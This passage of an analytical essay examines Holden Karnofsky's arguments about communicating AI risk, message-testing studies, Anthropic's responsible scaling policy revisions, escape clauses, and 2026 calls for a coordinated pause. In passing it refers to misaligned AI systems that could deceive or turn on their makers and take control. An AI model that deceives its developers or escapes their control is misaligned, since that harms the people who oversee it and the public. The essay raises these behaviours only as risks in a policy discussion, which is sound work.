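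Dropping "incautiously" is a good idea, because nearly everyone who builds AI thinks they are being careful. But the short message leaves out why speed would harm the person who hurries, so a listener could donate to safety research and still want their country to win. The argument about reach is also weak, because the break-even calculation shows that spreading a message to ten times as many people multiplies its effect by ten, and that effect is harmful if too few of them understand it.

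The same commenter warned against taking statements by OpenAI and DeepMind at face value, since companies that say they are racing to make AI safe may be racing largely to make money. A founder who believes that AI could kill everyone may still choose to add slightly to that risk and make a fortune rather than watch someone else get rich.

Henry Howard found the essay too self-assured, even "cultish," and complained that it relied on so many other posts that critics would struggle to find its ideas. He also could not tell which messages Karnofsky wanted people to spread, and could find only two: that people should compare AI to Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, and that AI might be dangerous even if it looks safe.

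Another commenter, sqgroves, replied that Howard's complaint about tone would apply equally to advice about which charities to support. They listed five of the messages and said the ideas were probably complicated enough to need the extra reading. In March 2023, Karnofsky agreed that readers needed a good deal of background, but said he had tried to make this easy by explaining each concept briefly and linking to a longer account.

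Howard's complaint that the messages were missing is unfair, because they were in the essay's headings. But his comment is a small example of the problem Karnofsky was trying to solve, since an interested reader took two points, one of them a comparison to a film, from a long and careful explanation.

### What happens when researchers test messages?

For a master's dissertation, an Oxford student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or it got out of control. One article was fearful, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

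The fearful article raised people's sense of the danger most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause on some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no clear difference between them. Beliefs about whether regulation would work seemed to matter even more than fear. This suggests communicators should explain what can be done about AI as well as what might go wrong.

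The student advised caution about the results because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. Only one article represented each tone, so something else in the wording might also explain the differences. Every article described both misuse and loss of control, so the experiment cannot show whether the message that AI endangers its own makers caused the extra support for a pause. This matters because the fear that an authoritarian government will misuse AI is also a common reason to race.

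Noah Wilson ran a pilot study with material closer to Karnofsky's. People spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence based on Cotra's analogy of a child who must hire an adult to run a company. Afterward, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. A short analogy can apparently change what people say about AI, but these results do not show that readers understood why a system might deceive its makers.

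*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging about warnings of extinction. In October 2025 the researchers asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three on each: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

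Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall. The researchers wrote in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but their detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. They suggested that it did poorly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, but they had not tested these explanations for AI.

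This method only compares messages with one another, so existential risk could rank last even if it made many people more willing to act. The results also concern what motivates people, whereas Karnofsky mostly wanted people to understand the problem.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommended that campaigners start with jobs and children, then press for rules that would also help with larger dangers, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. This kind of approach made Karnofsky nervous because it emphasizes the risks that are easiest to understand. If a government protects children from harmful chatbots, voters may think it has dealt with AI. The researchers acknowledged that campaigns might stall at measures such as age limits. But their plan has an advantage that Karnofsky did not discuss, since parents who worry about chatbots have no obvious reason to want their country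 to build a more powerful one first.

Neither the Oxford experiment nor *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reported whether any message made people want to race, the outcome Karnofsky feared. The Oxford result on a pause is the closest evidence available, and it is evidence against a backlash. But people who support a pause might change their minds if they learned that China would not join it. Zhang and Dafoe asked about competition with China in 2018, but their messages described accidents with military AI, not systems that develop their own goals.

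Researchers could test this directly by telling one group only that AI will be powerful and explaining to another how it could turn on its makers. They would then ask both groups whether their country should speed up if a rival refused to slow down. Officials and investors would be the most useful people to ask, since their reactions could start a race.

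## Did the demand to show safety first survive competition?

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky wrote that an AI project shouldn't decide on its own to release a potentially dangerous system, and should first have to show that the system is safe. Even someone who thinks AI is probably harmless can agree to this, since a harmless system ought to meet that requirement.

He also sketched how the demand might become law. The leading companies would start by promising not to build or deploy a system unless they could convincingly show it was safe. He gave the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to design or deploy AI for weapons. Once a company had made such a promise, he thought, employees who wanted to release something unsafe would struggle to get their way. Newer companies would feel pressure to follow, because refusing could put off recruits and investors. Eventually, governments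 would write similar principles into regulations and enforceable treaties.

For this to work, governments have to act before the promise becomes too hard to keep. A company can easily keep a promise that requires little and helps it hire, but it will find it much harder to wait months while a rival releases its next model.

### A pause, or a promise to pause

By October 2023, Karnofsky was spending much of his time persuading companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, which set out the protections a developer will need before it builds or releases more dangerous models. He had developed the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. People kept asking him whether he would prefer a pause, and he answered in *We're Not Ready* (2023).

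Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in roughly the current way. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would pause work on making AI more capable in general, including work on better algorithms and on the hardware for large training runs. They would lift the pause only when researchers knew how to go a bit further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and might then need to impose another. He thought this could go on for decades.

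But he was much less sure about campaigning for a pause, because the campaign might win only a partial one. If only some countries paused, researchers could move to the others. If governments temporarily banned large training runs but let hardware and algorithms improve, progress might jump when the ban ended, and the international race might be fiercer than before. And if the rules were easy to dodge, the people most worried about AI might leave its development to the least worried.

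Karnofsky thought the details of regulation mattered a great deal. He would probably welcome a US law against training runs larger than the current record, provided it had broad public support, even if other countries had not yet agreed to anything. He would oppose an unevenly enforced executive order that the next president was likely to overturn.

Responsible scaling policies seemed more promising to Karnofsky because people who disagreed with him could support them. Someone who finds the dangers far-fetched gives up little by agreeing to stop if they appear. Karnofsky hoped that broad agreement on when to pause would make it easier to pass regulation. He considered regulation necessary and expected it to be stricter than anything companies would impose on themselves. He recognized that governments might instead treat the companies' policies as sufficient.

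A commenter replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a global pause, and that moral stigma could shut down much of the industry without new laws. Another asked whether financial interests had influenced Karnofsky's preference for company policies. He had again disclosed that he had interests in OpenAI and in Anthropic, where his wife was president.

Karnofsky set out the general idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have particular protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay development or deployment if it needs more time. For example, a company might promise to protect a model more strongly against theft once the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

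He saw that careful developers might keep such promises while reckless ones rushed ahead, so he suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop following its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building more capable models.

The clause protects a careful company from falling behind, but it also releases the company from its promise when the race is close, which is when the company is most tempted to take risks. METR's suggested wording made the clause harder to use by requiring a company to tell its employees, its board and government authorities that it was going ahead even though this was no longer safe.

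### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels."

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on the RSP, and started pushing for a major revision the next month. The company released version 3 on February 24, 2026.

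By then, the early part of his 2023 sketch had largely come true. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The RSP had also pushed Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky wrote in a personal post that the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into giving such help without something much like the RSP, though he wasn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

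Anthropic gave three reasons for changing course. Its tests often could not show whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. The company added safeguards as a precaution, but evidence this weak was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act.

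The second reason was that governments had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. The third was that one company alone might be unable to provide the strictest protections. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

Karnofsky similarly wrote that he and his collaborators had overestimated how willing policymakers were to assume that AI is dangerous until someone proves it safe. The show-safety-first message depends on this assumption, so by his account the message had not persuaded the people who could enforce it.

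He also thought the old policy pressured Anthropic's staff to conclude that a model had not crossed a danger threshold. The company's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without something like a pause, perhaps for years. He expected the company to assess risks more honestly if admitting a high risk did not automatically force it to stop.

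### What Anthropic now promises about pausing

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026 without changing its basic approach. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that developers of dangerous models make a strong argument that they have contained the risk, and that independent bodies judge whether the argument is good enough. But it does not promise to meet this standard if its competitors don't.

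The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
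| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and has weak protections | No promise to delay |

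The last row describes an ordinary race. It is not one of Anthropic's own scenarios, but it follows from the other rows. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover, and Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That freedom lets careful managers pause, but it gives outsiders little basis for demanding that less careful managers do the same.

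The policy also works partly like METR's escape clause. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because competitors would create much of that risk anyway, it must publish what it knows about those competitors and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision, the company's board must approve the decision, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission.

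### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many people who read Karnofsky's post thought so. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, so that it could not give in to temptation later. Another said that people had made career decisions because they expected Anthropic to pause if its models became too dangerous. A third asked what a commitment was worth if the company could change it at any time.

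Karnofsky replied that everything he had written about if-then commitments relied on government action to make them work and generally allowed for escape clauses. He said he had never regarded a voluntary pause as a main goal. He had also expected the first version of a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and he said revising it had taken a year of hard work. But he wished the original RSP had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic would stop alone.

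His earlier writing supports his account of his own views. In February 2023 he advised companies to make public commitments that were generally non-binding, and his 2024 paper included the escape clause. Even the critic who complained about Anthropic's employees said Karnofsky had been clear and consistent with them.

This is a weaker defense of the company. Anthropic now writes that its previous policy committed it to keeping the risks from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, so people who took this as a promise to act alone read it correctly. The company also says it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers carry on. It could have kept the promise until that happened, and then publicly invoked an escape clause if necessary. Karnofsky wrote that this would not obviously have been wrong, but he thought the old requirements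 were already distorting the company's safety work.

The episode also counts against his 2023 argument that a promise would make it hard for a company to release something unsafe. Anthropic was able to weaken its promise, though it faced criticism for doing so.

Karnofsky wrote that no government had come close to requiring ambitious protections or conditional pauses. A commenter also disputed this, replying that under the European Union's code of practice, companies agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. This is close to the demand to show safety first, except that the developer makes the initial judgment about its own system.

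### Do developers want to slow down?

Karnofsky's case against one company pausing alone depends on his claim that too many other developers simply want to race. He made this claim in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, after Wiblin raised the common view that AI developers face a coordination problem, in which each would like to go slower but hurries because the others do. Karnofsky found this view "really weird." He thought some developers did not believe in the risks, and some might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history.

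Karnofsky said that if Anthropic slowed down, its competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work on the most advanced models. He wanted AI development to slow down, and he rated humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10. But he thought that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall.

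Anthropic, Karnofsky's employer, instead attributes the change in its policy to a "collective action problem." But Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the situation did not fit the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of such problems.

If developers would all like to slow down, they need to hear that others will too and that someone can check. If Karnofsky is right, many of them first need the danger-to-makers message, that their own systems could turn on them. Developers who understand this risk and still think it worth taking will not respond to either message. Only rules will stop them, so the message that companies should show safety first is better aimed at voters and officials.

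He did not name the companies he had in mind, which makes the claim hard to check. It also supports Anthropic's decision to stay in the race, and Wiblin told him that his family's share of the company was worth tens of millions of dollars, and conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the concern about a conflict of interest "totally legitimate." He said he had never cared much about money but did not expect people to believe him, and that they should judge his arguments with his incentives in mind.

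### Speaking up about regulation and China

Wiblin also asked whether Anthropic should call more loudly for strong regulation. Karnofsky mostly declined to judge, since he did not work on the company's policy team, but he doubted that it would help much, because asking for a policy does not reliably make it more likely. He thought that if Anthropic had joined the earlier calls for a government license to build advanced AI, it would have lost credibility and there would still be no license. He expected any dramatic shift in political will to come from new evidence about misaligned AI, or from an incident that made the danger more concrete.

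This view of messages is more modest than the one in his 2023 essay. He still praised people who try to alarm the public into supporting strict international rules, although he thought some of them were ineffective. He also saw a lot of promise in asking companies for safety measures that would not burden them much. At Open Philanthropy, he had seen animal welfare campaigners get companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, sometimes after only a handful of protesters turned up. New laws were much harder to win. He said the goal was to improve the situation, even if it still wasn't good.

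Studies often find that a message greatly changes what people say they believe. In the 80,000 Hours interview, while discussing whether AI could manipulate people, Karnofsky thought this was largely because researchers ask about subjects that people have barely considered. Changing how people vote or behave is much harder. This applies equally to campaigns about AI risk, and is a reason to be cautious about the message experiments by the Oxford student and Wilson, which measured opinions. Karnofsky also said that people will believe and do extraordinary things for friends and allies, which supports his earlier advice to talk to people who already know you.

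Karnofsky said he hoped the United States and other democracies would keep their lead over China in AI. He thought a country that was well ahead might find it easier to propose that everyone stop racing, since a close rival could win by cheating on a deal. This sounds like Aschenbrenner's plan, except that Karnofsky did not want the United States to use its lead to crush everyone else. He wondered whether it should start saying publicly that it aimed to get through the arrival of advanced AI without big changes in the balance of power.

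Such a message could address the fear that a rival will use AI to dominate everyone else, which Karnofsky's six earlier messages mostly did not address. A credible assurance that nobody is seeking to dominate would give governments less reason to hurry. But a government that is trying to stay ahead would find it hard to make this assurance credible, and he did not explain how it could.

He had also become more doubtful that anyone can tell whether their work on AI helps. Research that makes AI systems easier to control could create false confidence or help the wrong person seize power. Even a good researcher might do net harm by annoying someone important. He thought a project usually had only a slightly better than 50% chance of doing more good than harm. The backfire argument was originally about messages, but he now saw similar risks in almost everything people do about AI, so staying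 quiet and doing research is not a safe alternative.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would allow a coordinated pause in AI development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered that the United States could not pause because China would not.

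Anthropic's call fits Karnofsky's hope that companies would act against their narrow commercial interests, though a coordinated pause would hurt the company's business far less than pausing alone. It also partly meets the demand of a critic who wrote in February that Anthropic should be shouting for help if competition was forcing it to drop its safety commitments.

The petition fits his hopes better. In 2023, he expected companies to adopt safety promises partly because refusing would put off recruits. Employees who are hard to replace can apply the same pressure from inside. The number of signatures also suggests that more people inside AI companies want to slow down than his 2025 remarks implied, although the people who sign petitions rarely decide how fast a company moves.

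Bessent's answer is close to what Karnofsky feared from governments preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. It also resembles his worry about a partial pause, in which some countries stop and others carry on. But it does not show that warnings about AI backfired. A similar attitude appears in the leaked memo that Zhang and Dafoe quoted in their 2018 experiment, long before the recent calls for a pause.

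Bessent's argument reflects the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. It also doesn't depend on misunderstanding the danger, as the friend in Karnofsky's story did, so a clearer explanation of misalignment is less likely to change it than evidence that China would keep to a deal. In his February post, Karnofsky argued that the leader in a race is often the most credible party to offer a draw. If the United States is ahead, its government is better placed than China's to find out whether a deal is possible.
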